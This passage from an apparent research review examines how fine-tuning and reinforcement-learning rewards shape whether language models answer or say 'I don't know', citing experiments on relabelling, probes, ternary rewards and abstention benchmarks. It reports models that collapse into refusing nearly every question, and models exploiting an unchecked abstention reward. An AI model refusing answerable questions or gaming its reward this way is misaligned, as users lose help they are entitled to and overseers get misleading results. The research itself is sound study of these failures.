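The model in the reference-answers row was trained on answers alone, with no "I don't know" targets. Its abstention rate under the same invitation fell from 33.0% to zero on MMLU and from 25.3% to 6.9% on TriviaQA, but it did not fall on Natural Questions, which was not in the training data. The targets were reference answers to randomly chosen questions, including ones the model couldn't answer, rather than the model's own verified outputs. The result still shows that training only on correct answers can remove abstentions, at least on questions like those in training.

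### Leaving out borderline questions

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, also leave questions out, but they choose them based on the model's internals. A pass/fail test mislabels some questions because of lucky guesses or wrongly formatted answers, and they expected most of the mislabelled questions to lie near the border between what the model knows and what it doesn't.

Their method, GeoDe, starts with 10,000 TriviaQA questions, which the model answers and a judge marks. A probe, here a simple logistic regression, then learns to predict from the model's internal representation of a question whether the model will get it right. Geometrically, the probe is a flat boundary between "known" and "unknown", and each new question lies at a signed distance from it:

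distance = (w · x + b) ÷ ‖w‖

Here x is the representation, and w and b are the probe's learned parameters. The researchers run the remaining training questions through the probe and keep only the 25% farthest from the boundary. Questions on the "known" side keep their reference answers as targets, and the others get "I don't know". The researchers rely on the probe to set these targets and don't check whether the model can answer these particular questions.

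The probe did little better than chance on the tenth of questions closest to the boundary. Its AUROC there, a measure of how well it separates the two groups, was below 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Accuracy rose steadily with distance from the boundary.

An and colleagues scored each fine-tuned model with the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering questions the original model got right and one for abstaining on questions it got wrong. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA.

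| Training questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain relabelling | 75.0 |
| GeoDe, farthest 25% from the boundary | 77.6 |
| Middle 25% | 74.6 |
| Nearest 25% | 73.2 |
| Only questions with all 10 samples correct or all 10 wrong | 76.2 |

The ordering fits their explanation, but the differences are small. Even the quarter that should have the worst labels scored within two points of plain relabelling. The filter in the last row uses repeated sampling instead of a probe and recovered about half the gain. It also beat the other version of GeoDe, which reads the representation after the model has answered (75.6). This simpler filter may be good enough for a pipeline that already samples each question many times.

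Keeping too few questions lowered the score more than keeping borderline ones. The score was 68.1 with 6.25% of the questions and 75.4 with 75%. In the 100-question pool, dropping the borderline cases would leave the 50 known and 20 unknown questions for training. The successor's answers to the 30 partly known questions would then depend on how it generalises, as its answers to the unknown questions did under the correctness filter.

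In a separate experiment, An and colleagues fixed the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share that kept their answers. As that share grew, both accuracy and hallucinations rose. The researchers conclude that this kind of fine-tuning cannot remove over-refusal and hallucination at the same time. They tested short questions and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show how the method would perform on long reasoning.

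### Questions that come with documents

Many deployed systems search for documents and give them to the model with the question. This complicates relabelling, because the "I don't know" labels were based on what the model could answer from memory.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested Qwen-2.5-7B after training it on questions relabelled as in R-Tuning. They classed a question as one the model should answer if the model usually got it right in repeated samples without documents, and measured over-refusal as the share of those questions on which it abstained.

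| Over-refusal | No documents | Ten irrelevant documents | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.0% | 35.5% | 0.0% |
| Relabelled | 10.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% |
| Relabelled, with irrelevant documents in training | 3.9% | 27.0% | 17.1% |

Irrelevant documents made even the untuned model abstain on a third of the questions it could answer, and relabelling nearly doubled that share. The third model trained on questions with irrelevant documents, and its target was the answer if it knew the answer and "I don't know" if it didn't. It learned to rely on its memory despite the irrelevant documents. But when a relevant document was present, it abstained more often than either of the other models, apparently because it had learned to treat documents as useless.

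An and colleagues found a related drawback when they gave models documents that contained the answer. The untuned model answered 71.2% of the questions correctly and 28.8% wrongly. After plain relabelling the figures were 61.0% and 11.8%, and after GeoDe they were 51.5% and 9.2%. The GeoDe model therefore abstained on about four questions in ten even though it had been given the answer. Some of those abstentions replaced misreadings, but accuracy also fell by about 20 points.

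Two of the other training schemes in the Qwen experiment used only correct answers as targets, with relevant documents supplied. When given ten irrelevant documents, the untuned model abstained on 36.3% of all questions, while the models trained with these two schemes abstained on none. Their accuracy improved to 40% and 43%, but they answered all the remaining questions incorrectly.

### Teaching the missing answer

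A developer who has the correct answers to failed questions, or documents that contain them, can teach the model those answers instead. Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection*.

GPT-3.5 wrote 5,780 questions from Wikipedia articles. The model being trained answered each question with the relevant passage, and 10 more times without it. A separate language model estimated how strongly the unaided answers contradicted the aided one. If the average contradiction score was above 0.5, the question counted as unknown and stayed in the training set. Questions the model already handled were dropped, which is roughly the reverse of a correctness filter. A second check removed questions for which the answers given with the passage disagreed with each other.

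This stage used Direct Preference Optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. The preferred response was the aided answer, and the rejected one was the unaided answer that contradicted it most. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 200 new questions with those of its version from before this stage, judging which were more truthful. The newly trained 7-billion-parameter model won 40.4% of the comparisons, lost 9.9% and tied the rest.

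Leaving out known questions also protected other abilities. On five general benchmarks, the same model averaged 53.3 after training on unknown questions only, 50.9 after training on all questions, and 53.1 before either kind of training.

Where a source exists, teaching the model the answer seems better than relabelling, since a correct answer is more useful than an honest abstention. But teaching does not directly help with questions that have no source, and it may make the model less willing to abstain on them, because every preferred response in the training set answers a question the model had got wrong. Yeo and colleagues measured truthfulness but not abstention.

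Their selection may also skip questions on which the model abstains. "I don't know" doesn't contradict a correct answer, so an honest abstention would probably get a low contradiction score, and the question would count as known. This stage would then leave the abstention unchanged, but it wouldn't teach the model the answer.

### Labels that go out of date

An "I don't know" target records what one model could not answer on one occasion. A developer who reuses the relabelled dataset for the next model assumes that the next model has the same gaps.

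Of the 5,780 questions in Yeo and colleagues' experiment, 4,172 were unknown to the 1.1-billion-parameter model, 2,379 to the 7B model and 2,234 to the 13B model. If someone labelled every question the smallest model failed "I don't know" and then trained the largest model on those labels, at least 1,938 of the 4,172 labels, or 46%, would be wrong for the largest model. The exact share is uncertain because the threshold for "unknown" may not mean quite the same thing for models of different sizes.

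Relabelling can also leave a confident answer as the target for a question the model can't answer. This happens in distillation when the teacher knows the answer and the student doesn't, because the teacher's successes determine which questions keep an answer. With the 13B model as the teacher and the 1.1B model as the student, this would affect at least 1,938 questions.

Generations of one model differ less than models of different sizes do, but they still change. In R-Tuning's ParaRel results, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 25 points, which shows how much one round can change a model. Out-of-date labels also distort evaluation. For example, An and colleagues' score has no entry for a question that the original model failed and the tuned model answers correctly.

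Relabelling the questions in every generation takes little extra compute, because the training loop already samples the current model. But once a model has learned to abstain on a question, its new samples are abstentions, so the question fails again and is labelled "I don't know" again, even if the model has since become able to answer it. Over several rounds, the model can therefore lose answers through relabelling, much as it can lose abstentions through the correctness filter.

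As a bad case, suppose that every relabelled question in the pool gets an abstention from then on, and that the chances of answering the other questions correctly stay the same. With one attempt per question in each round, only about 36 of the 50 known questions and 2 of the 30 partly known ones would still have an answer as their target after three rounds. If questions were relabelled only when none of 8 samples was correct, all 50 known questions and about 28 of the partly known ones would still have one. Real losses with one attempt should be slower, because training on correct answers makes them more likely next time.

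A developer could break the cycle by prompting the model for its best guesses and relabelling only the questions on which those guesses also fail. This shows whether the model can produce the answer when it can't abstain, though on multiple-choice questions it brings back the lucky guesses. A ternary reward avoids stored labels because it scores the current model's outputs.

All the experiments in this section stopped after one generation. Yeo and colleagues trained for a single round and name further rounds as future work, and the relabelling studies each fine-tuned an untuned model once. They therefore measure how relabelling affects the model whose failures supplied the labels, and the effect on later models has to be estimated with calculations like the one above.

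## Rewards that score "I don't know" separately

With a ternary reward, the developer sets the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, and the model's current samples then determine which questions it learns to abstain on. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the chosen values. In one experiment, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining produced a model that abstained on 99.9% of questions.

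### The break-even chance

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer to a question has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

Chow published this rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. With no penalty, as in 0/1 grading, any chance above zero of being right justifies a guess. With a penalty of 1, the chance must be above 50%. Kalai and colleagues told frontier models that the penalty was 3 or 9, which raises the threshold to 75% or 90%.

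If a model is right with probability p when it answers, it breaks even at a penalty of p ÷ (1 − p) for each wrong answer. For a model that is right 70.1% of the time, that penalty is 0.701 ÷ 0.299, or about 2.34.

Many developers fix the penalty and vary the reward for abstaining. If an abstention earns *a* points, the threshold becomes (*a* + *L*) ÷ (1 + *L*).

| Correct | Abstaining | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
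|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.3 | −1 | 65% |
| 1 | 0 | −2.34 | 70% |

The rule applies to each question separately. In the earlier pool of 100 questions, an ideal learner facing a penalty of 1 would answer the 50 known questions and abstain on the 20 unknown ones. On the other 30, answering and abstaining would have the same expected score.

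### What GRPO does with three values

In a group with three correct, three wrong and two abstaining responses, the binary reward pushed abstentions and errors down equally. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the same group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.87. After normalization, each correct response gets +1.15, each wrong one gets −1.15, and each abstention gets 0.

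| Correct / wrong / abstaining | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong answer | Advantage of an abstention | The same under a binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 / 0 / 1 | +0.38 | none in group | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| 3 / 3 / 2 | +1.15 | −1.15 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 1 / 5 / 2 | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 | −0.38 |
| 0 / 4 / 4 | none in group | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The ternary reward still discourages a lone abstention among seven correct responses, which helps prevent over-refusal. It also provides a training signal in the last row, where the binary reward provided none.

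An abstention gains probability whenever the group's average reward is below zero, which with these values means wrong answers outnumber correct ones. For a wrong-answer penalty of L, this happens when the share of attempts that are correct falls below L ÷ (1 + L). GRPO therefore applies Chow's rule with the group's success rate as its estimate of p. This estimate is noisy. If the model attempts a question eight times with a 60% chance of being right each time, about 17% of groups will contain more wrong answers than correct ones.

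Wei and colleagues say that abstention is penalised in any group that contains a correct response, but the row with one correct and five wrong responses is a counterexample. Abstention did fall during their training run in groups with at least one correct response, so correct answers probably outnumbered wrong ones in most of those groups.

### TruthRL and its baselines

Wei and colleagues trained two assistant models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. A larger language model judged the answers against reference answers. Every prompt, including those for the untuned models, included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if uncertain.

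The baselines cover most of the methods discussed so far. Plain fine-tuning uses only reference answers. This version of R-Tuning replaces the target with "I don't know" when none of 256 sampled responses is correct, a far stricter test than the original method's single attempt. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps a correct response if the model produced one. Otherwise, it keeps one of the model's own responses whose reasoning ends in "I don't know". RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and RLKF is a variant whose reward model scores refusals higher on questions outside the language model's knowledge.

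The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG without retrieved documents. The abstention column is 100% minus the accuracy and hallucination rates, and the last column is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Change in accuracy (points) | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, prompted | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% | | 39% |
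| Plain fine-tuning | 24.3% | 75.7% | 0% | −6.3 | 24% |
| Binary reward | 35.3% | 64.5% | 0.2% | +4.7 | 35% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with "I don't know" responses | 29.9% | 46.7% | 23.4% | −0.7 | 39% |
| RLHF | 28.3% | 45.7% | 26.0% | −2.3 | 38% |
| RLKF | 22.1% | 28.1% | 49.8% | −8.5 | 44% |
| R-Tuning | 14.5% | 21.9% | 63.6% | −16.1 | 40% |
| Ternary reward | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% | −5.7 | 74% |

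The untuned model abstained on a fifth of the questions, and training with a binary reward nearly eliminated these abstentions. Abstention fell by 21 points, while correct answers rose by less than 5 points and errors by more than 16. This is stronger evidence than the binary runs discussed earlier, because here the starting model did abstain and the evaluation measured its abstentions.

The R-Tuning and ternary-reward models abstained about equally often but differed greatly in which questions they abstained on. The R-Tuning model was right on 40% of the questions it attempted, and the ternary model on 74%. R-Tuning's accuracy is low partly because of fine-tuning on short reference answers, which by itself lowered accuracy to 24.3%. But R-Tuning's abstentions also replaced many correct answers.

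Accuracy with the ternary reward was 5.7 points lower than the untuned model's and 10.4 points lower than with the binary reward. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gaps were only 1.4 and 4.1 points, while abstention rose from 15.4% to 45.0%. On MuSiQue, a harder dataset whose questions each require several facts, the Qwen model with the ternary reward abstained on 91% of questions. Most of these abstentions replaced errors, but accuracy also fell by more than half, from 7.9% to 3.6%.

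Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with abstaining responses changed the abstention rate very little, from 21.3% to 23.4% for Qwen and from 15.4% to 11.5% for Llama. Wei and colleagues did not run the version that keeps only correct responses, so the table does not show how much abstention that version would have removed.

These baselines offer some evidence on whether an "I don't know" target should be a fixed phrase or the model's own reasoning. After training on CRAG, Wei and colleagues tested the models on GSM8K's grade-school word problems. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%. The model trained on its own reasoning solved 79.5% and abstained on 0.9%, close to the untuned model's 83.0% and 0.7%. The ternary model solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%. Training on a fixed phrase seems to have made the R-Tuning model abstain in general, even on problems it could easily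 solve.

### Verifiers, labels and reward levels

Wei and colleagues varied several parts of the Llama setup on CRAG with retrieved documents. They tried three rewards for abstaining, keeping the reward at +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
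| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. However, they measure balance as accuracy minus hallucination rate, which is the same formula as the reward with 0 for abstaining. A developer who thinks a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good would prefer the last row.

The verifier matters at least as much as the reward values. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a rule-based check, wrong answers fell to 3.6% and correct answers to zero, so the model abstained on about 96% of questions. They attribute this to the judge's better handling of nuance and partly correct answers. A more specific cause, based on Chow's rule, may be that a strict check rejects some correct answers because of their wording, which lowers the model's apparent success rate. A model that is right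 57% of the time would be scored right only 46% of the time by a check that accepts four in five correct answers, and with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers it would do better to abstain.

They also tried adding stored labels to the reward, giving +1 for abstaining on questions that the original model had failed in all 256 samples. This helped the binary reward, raising abstention from 0.2% to 11.4%. It made the ternary reward slightly worse, which they attributed to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

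Wei and colleagues also trained on preference pairs for several rounds and reported the abstention rate of each successive model, which is rare. In each round, the pairs favored "I don't know" over a wrong answer on questions the model could not answer, and a correct answer over a wrong one on other questions. The untuned model abstained on 7.7% of questions. The rate was 5.8% after the initial training, then 5.3%, 4.1%, 13.0% and 13.2% after the four further rounds. Abstention fell at first and then rose above the untuned rate, which is possible when the pairs keep including "I don't know" as a preferred answer.

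### A penalty the model cannot meet

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the break-even penalty directly. Their terms can mislead, because in these experiments answering is the "honest" act and "I don't know" is the bluff, since it earns a guaranteed reward that no program checks. A run "collapses" when the model says "I don't know" to nearly every question.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, which gives the break-even penalty of 2.34. Training ran for 100 steps with penalties from a quarter of that value to four times it, and abstention was then measured on 500 new problems.

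| Penalty for a wrong answer | Success rate needed | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (two runs) | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 (two runs) | 90% | at least 99% in both |

The untrained model abstained on 2% of problems. Well above the break-even point, the trained model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Below that point, it answered nearly everything, including most of the problems where its success rate was too low to justify answering.

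With a penalty of 2.93, the model kept answering although its initial success rate was 70.1%, below the 75% it needed. Training also improved its arithmetic, and its success rate passed 75% within 40 steps, before abstentions could replace the answers. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between accuracy and abstention. With a penalty of 9.4, the model needed 90% but reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other, and it stopped answering in both.

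They tested the race explanation on logic puzzles with a control they call a lottery. It rewards attempts at random, at the starting model's success rate, so getting better does not raise the reward. In nine matched pairs that started below the break-even point, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the runs with a real checker survived. They did not run a lottery for abstention, but success on the arithmetic problems also rose at the lowest penalty, where the model hardly abstained. The improvement therefore did not come only from skipping hard problems.

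In these results, Chow's rule predicts whether a model abstains at all better than it predicts which questions the model abstains on. At 2.93, the model abstained on 11% of the problems that it had solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the rest. It abstained more often on hard problems, as the rule predicts, but much less often than it would have if it had followed the rule on each question. TruthRL's models came closer to doing that. The untuned Qwen model was right on only 39% of its CRAG attempts, below the 50% needed for answering to score better than abstaining, but after training with the ternary reward it still answered a third of the questions, with good accuracy. Factual questions may be easier to separate into those a model can and can't answer, because a model tends either to know a fact or not, whereas word problems look much alike.

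Bottman and Oblomkov advise rewarding generously at first and tightening the reward once the model's success rate exceeds the new threshold. On the harder of their two puzzle tasks, this kept the share of honest verdicts at 67% or more in three runs, while training the same model under the strict reward from the start reduced the share to between 4% and 15%. For abstention, the equivalent is a small penalty that grows as the model improves.

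That advice carries a risk they do not test. A reward with a very small penalty is close to a binary reward, and could leave too few abstentions for the later, larger penalty to reinforce. A developer would therefore need to watch the abstention rate as well as the success rate, and raise the penalty once the model succeeds often enough but before abstentions disappear from the samples.

Given the spillover they found on code, rewarding "I don't know" on unanswerable training questions should also raise the success rate that the model needs to keep answering other questions. This may partly explain why accuracy fell in Song and colleagues' experiment as the share of unanswerable problems grew, although Bottman and Oblomkov's abstention runs contained no such questions.

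### Multiple choice and open questions

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of rewards for abstaining with two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance-exam questions. The paper added "I don't know" as a fifth option and gave a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
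|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6% | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0% |

Jha and colleagues describe the larger model as more robust to abstention rewards, perhaps because it is better calibrated. The break-even chance explains most of the difference without assuming better calibration. Before training, Granite was right on 48% of the questions it attempted, below a break-even chance of 50%, and it abstained on most questions as soon as the reward reached 0. Qwen was right on 71%, still above a break-even chance of 65%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the jump from 7% to 78% is too large to be noise.

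The same method did not teach Granite to abstain on open-ended competition mathematics. Granite rarely answered "I don't know" there, doing so in about 0.03% of responses, or roughly 19 times in one pass through 8,000 problems with eight responses each. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it solved 66% of the problems, got 34% wrong and never abstained. Jha and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration. The repeated-rounds calculation predicted the same difficulty for a reward introduced after abstentions have become rare.

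They got around it by first fine-tuning the model to abstain. In one version, they replaced the targets of 30% of the problems, chosen at random, with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, this model solved 35% of problems, got 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They compare it with the untrained model, whose accuracy was about 10 points higher. The accuracy of the model trained by reinforcement learning alone was 31 points higher.

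Choosing the "I don't know" problems by R-Tuning's method, from those the model had failed, worked worse. The resulting model solved 21.3%, got 33.7% wrong and abstained on 44.4%. Jha and colleagues think this happened because about 60% of the training targets were "I don't know", instead of 30%, and reinforcement learning could not undo the effect. If so, fine-tuning only has to get the model to say "I don't know" at all, and the reward can then teach it when to say it.

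### The search agent that stopped answering

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme collapse, in *To Answer or to Abstain*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several steps. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0, and a refusal (the response "not enough information") a fixed amount. They trained one version directly from the original model and another after first fine-tuning it on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger teacher.

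| Reward for refusing | Trained from the original model: correct / refused | Trained after fine-tuning: correct / refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3% / 1.7% | 55.2% / 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 0% / 99.9% | not run |
| 0.10 | 0% / 99.9% | not run |
| 0.20 | 0% / 92.1% | 48.8% / 23.9% |
| 0.40 | not run | 46.9% / 33.8% |
| 0.80 | not run | 42.6% / 44.1% |

With a reward of 0.05 for refusing, answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above 5%. The model trained without a reward for refusing ended up right about half the time, so refusing everything was a very poor policy. The model probably learned to refuse everything because of the early training steps and GRPO's rescaling of rewards. An untrained agent often fails to search well, while refusing takes only a few words. In a group of 16 with 15 failures and one refusal, the refusal gets an advantage of +3.87, the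 same as a lone correct answer would get. Once nearly every response is a refusal, the rewards in a group are all equal, so training no longer pushes the model back toward answering.

The fine-tuned agent could already search, and its refusals stayed moderate. Fine-tuning used only successful searches, so it was a form of distillation with a correctness filter. Abstention was still recoverable, since a reward of 0.2 brought refusals to 23.9% with a prompt that told the agent it could refuse.

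Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same values without a collapse in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*: 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a badly formatted one. Their training data mixed trivia, answerable mathematics and unanswerable mathematics. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B went from 33.7% correct and 65.9% wrong to 45.4% correct and 28.9% wrong, leaving about a quarter of the questions unanswered. On unanswerable mathematics, its rate of correct refusals rose from 5.5% to 74.2%. Their models needed no search and could answer a third of the trivia questions before training, which supports the view that the starting success rate determines whether a small reward for abstaining is harmless.

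Wang and colleagues also saw a model become more cautious before it became more accurate. In one run, wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 steps, and accuracy rose clearly only afterwards. If that run had stopped early, the model would have seemed to have learned only to abstain.

### Rewards that adjust themselves

Several methods from 2026 try to prevent collapse by changing the reward during training or from question to question. Zhang and colleagues call theirs AWA-RL. They first measure how often an ordinary search agent, trained without any reward for abstaining, answers each training question correctly. The reward for refusing that question is then

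1 − p^γ

where p is the measured success rate (never counted as less than 5%) and γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that they call "courage". With γ = 1, refusing a question with a 25% success rate earns 0.75, so a 25% chance of earning 1 is not worth taking. With γ = 0.2, the reward falls to about 0.24, and answering just about pays. A second adjustment acts on the whole batch. If the model refuses more often than these success rates imply, the reward for refusing falls towards −1, and if it refuses too seldom, the reward rises towards 1.

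With γ = 0.2, the agent trained from the original model no longer collapsed. It answered 45.9% of questions correctly and refused 24.6%. The fine-tuned agent answered 52.9% correctly and refused 19.2%, and 66.2% of its attempts were right. A fixed reward of 0.2 had produced 48.8% correct answers overall and 64.9% among attempts, so the adjustment raised accuracy by about four points with similar reliability. Zhang and colleagues did not test the two adjustments separately, and the batch-level one may have been mainly responsible for preventing collapse.

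Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in *KARL* by training in two stages. According to Bottman and Oblomkov's review, they found that a fixed ternary reward locks in early over-abstention, so they separate exploration from calibrating when to abstain. The same review covers work by Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), who include a version that keeps the reward for the safe response at a fixed multiple of the model's current success rate, so that, in Chow's terms, the threshold moves with the model. *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) extends the reward to the clarification that follows a refusal.

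### Paying for stated confidence

A reward can also act on doubt that comes with an answer, which a ternary reward ignores. Wei and colleagues contrast their method with RLCR, from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in which the model gives an answer together with a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is

correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is highest when c equals p, and it then comes to p². A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it states 30%, and −0.4 if it states 100%. Honest doubt pays, but answering never pays less than zero, so the model has no reason to abstain.

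Wei and colleagues correctly object that a perfectly calibrated model that always answers will still give wrong answers to questions beyond its knowledge. But a developer can apply Chow's rule afterwards by withholding answers below a chosen confidence, and can change the cut-off without retraining. A ternary reward fixes the cut-off during training, so stated confidence is more flexible, provided that someone acts on it.

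### Abstaining only when invited

In all of these experiments on abstention rewards, the training prompts told the model that it could abstain. Wang and colleagues included an instruction to respond "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in half of the training prompts and none of the test prompts. The model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

They conclude that the ability to abstain depends on the instruction and recommend that developers put one in the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation. They describe the test briefly and do not name the model, so the result needs replication. The model may have almost never abstained on training prompts without the instruction, leaving almost no abstentions there for the reward to reinforce. The half of the training with the instruction could then teach the model to abstain when invited, while the half without it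 could teach the model to answer.

This dependence on the prompt may be specific to how the model was trained, since Li and colleagues' fine-tuning raised abstention scores even when the prompt didn't ask for abstentions. A developer who fine-tunes can also delete the request for abstentions from the prompts before training, as suggested for relabelling. Without such steps, a high abstention rate in a paper is a result for the model with that prompt, and the model may answer everything when a user writes a different one.

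## What released models and published training recipes show

Developers of released models change many parts of the training loop at once, so it is much harder to trace an effect to its cause than in controlled experiments, where researchers change one part at a time. But some developers publish their recipes, which at least show whether abstentions get into the training data.

### A recipe that keeps abstentions

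One training recipe published in 2026 includes a dataset made to teach a model when to abstain. The developers take passages from openly licensed public sources, and a language model writes six questions from each passage, with a short answer and a supporting quotation for each question. Automatic checks reject questions that give away the answer, that make sense only alongside the passage, or whose answer the passage doesn't support.

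A language model then decides whether to keep each surviving question's answer or replace it with "I don't know". It replaces answers that depend on a particular product, record, version or jurisdiction, or on a date that the question doesn't give. A question about the calories in a granola bar would get "I don't know", because brands differ, and so would a question about the current unemployment rate. The Germain question would probably keep its answer, because the year of her death doesn't change.

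This is a form of relabelling, but the label depends on the question and not on what a particular model can answer, so it stays valid as models improve, unlike the labels in R-Tuning. But it doesn't mark which questions the model can't answer.

Abstentions on unknown questions enter the training data through the filter instead. The developers sample four responses to each question, using a prompt that allows abstaining. They keep every response that is fully correct or abstains, and discard the rest. A question with no correct response therefore stays in the data if at least one response abstains.

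Here is what the two kinds of filter would keep from the earlier pool of 100 questions, with four samples per question.

| | Expected samples: correct / wrong / abstaining | Kept by a correctness filter | Kept if abstentions also pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 known questions | 180 / 10 / 10 | 180 | 190 |
| 30 partly known questions | 48 / 48 / 24 | 48 | 72 |
| 20 unknown questions | 0 / 40 / 40 | 0 | 40 |
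| All 100 | 228 / 98 / 74 | 228 | 302 |

Because the filter removes only wrong answers, abstentions would make up about a quarter of the kept samples, compared with 18.5% of all samples. About 19 of the 20 unknown questions would remain, with only abstentions as targets, so the training data would no longer be consistent with "always answer".

The filter also keeps the 10 abstentions on known questions, which are over-refusals. A developer could remove most of these by dropping abstentions on questions where most of the other samples are correct.

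How well such a mixture works is uncertain. Wei and colleagues used a similar mixture in their version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and it changed abstention very little. But they kept only one response per question, so no question could have both an abstention and a correct answer in the training data.

The prompt is also a concern because it comes from an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. If the developers leave that prompt in the training examples, the model may learn to abstain mainly when a prompt invites it to, as Wang and colleagues' model apparently did. A good score on the same test would then overstate how often the model abstains in ordinary use.

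### What other recipes do with failed questions

Most of the recipes discussed earlier have no place for an abstention.

| Recipe | Responses it keeps for fine-tuning | What happens to a question with no correct response |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Correct ones | It adds nothing to the fine-tuning data |
| Aryabhata (2025) | Correct ones, from four samples | The developers save it for reinforcement learning |
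| Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning (2026) | Correct ones | The procedure seeks a correct response for it |
| The 2026 abstention dataset | Fully correct ones and abstentions | It stays if at least one sample abstains |

The first three recipes are mainly for mathematics and other problems with checkable answers, while the abstention dataset consists of factual questions. A developer could reasonably combine them in one pipeline, but the three recipes would still contribute many examples of answering and none of abstaining.

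Developers can also encourage abstention after the rest of training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) starts with Qwen3-8B, a fully post-trained model. On short factual questions, with abstention allowed, the released model made many errors and rarely abstained when it didn't know the answer. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with a reward that favours expressing uncertainty over giving a wrong answer. This reward is binary, but unlike the binary reward defined earlier, it doesn't treat an abstention as an error.

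After this training, the model abstained on 55.2% of the short factual questions in PopQA and 27.5% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. It would otherwise have got most of the questions it skipped wrong. With a moderate penalty for drifting from the original model, accuracy stayed about the same.

The researchers' explanation is that the released model could already express uncertainty, so the reward only had to encourage it. If so, a released model that rarely abstains may still be able to. Qwen3-8B evidently still abstained often enough in training for the reward to reinforce abstention.

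### Why released models are hard to interpret

A low abstention rate isn't enough to show that the correctness filter caused it. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* distinguishes three influences on a model: the reward signal during training, developers' use of benchmark scores to choose which models to release, and later training for honesty. The first two discourage abstention when it earns no credit, and the third encourages it. According to the paper, fairer benchmark scoring would change which models developers release. It would change the training signal only where a benchmark is also used as training data, as GSM8K is.

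A high abstention rate is just as ambiguous, because honesty training may have restored "I don't know" answers that an earlier stage removed. Most developers disclose too little about their data for outsiders to separate these influences. Models that share a starting point are easier to compare, and the largest public test of abstention includes several such models.

### AbstentionBench

To build *AbstentionBench*, a team at Meta reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 17 in which abstaining is sometimes the right response. They made three more from well-known mathematics and science tests by copying questions and deleting the information before the final sentence. A model should answer the original question and abstain on the shortened copy.

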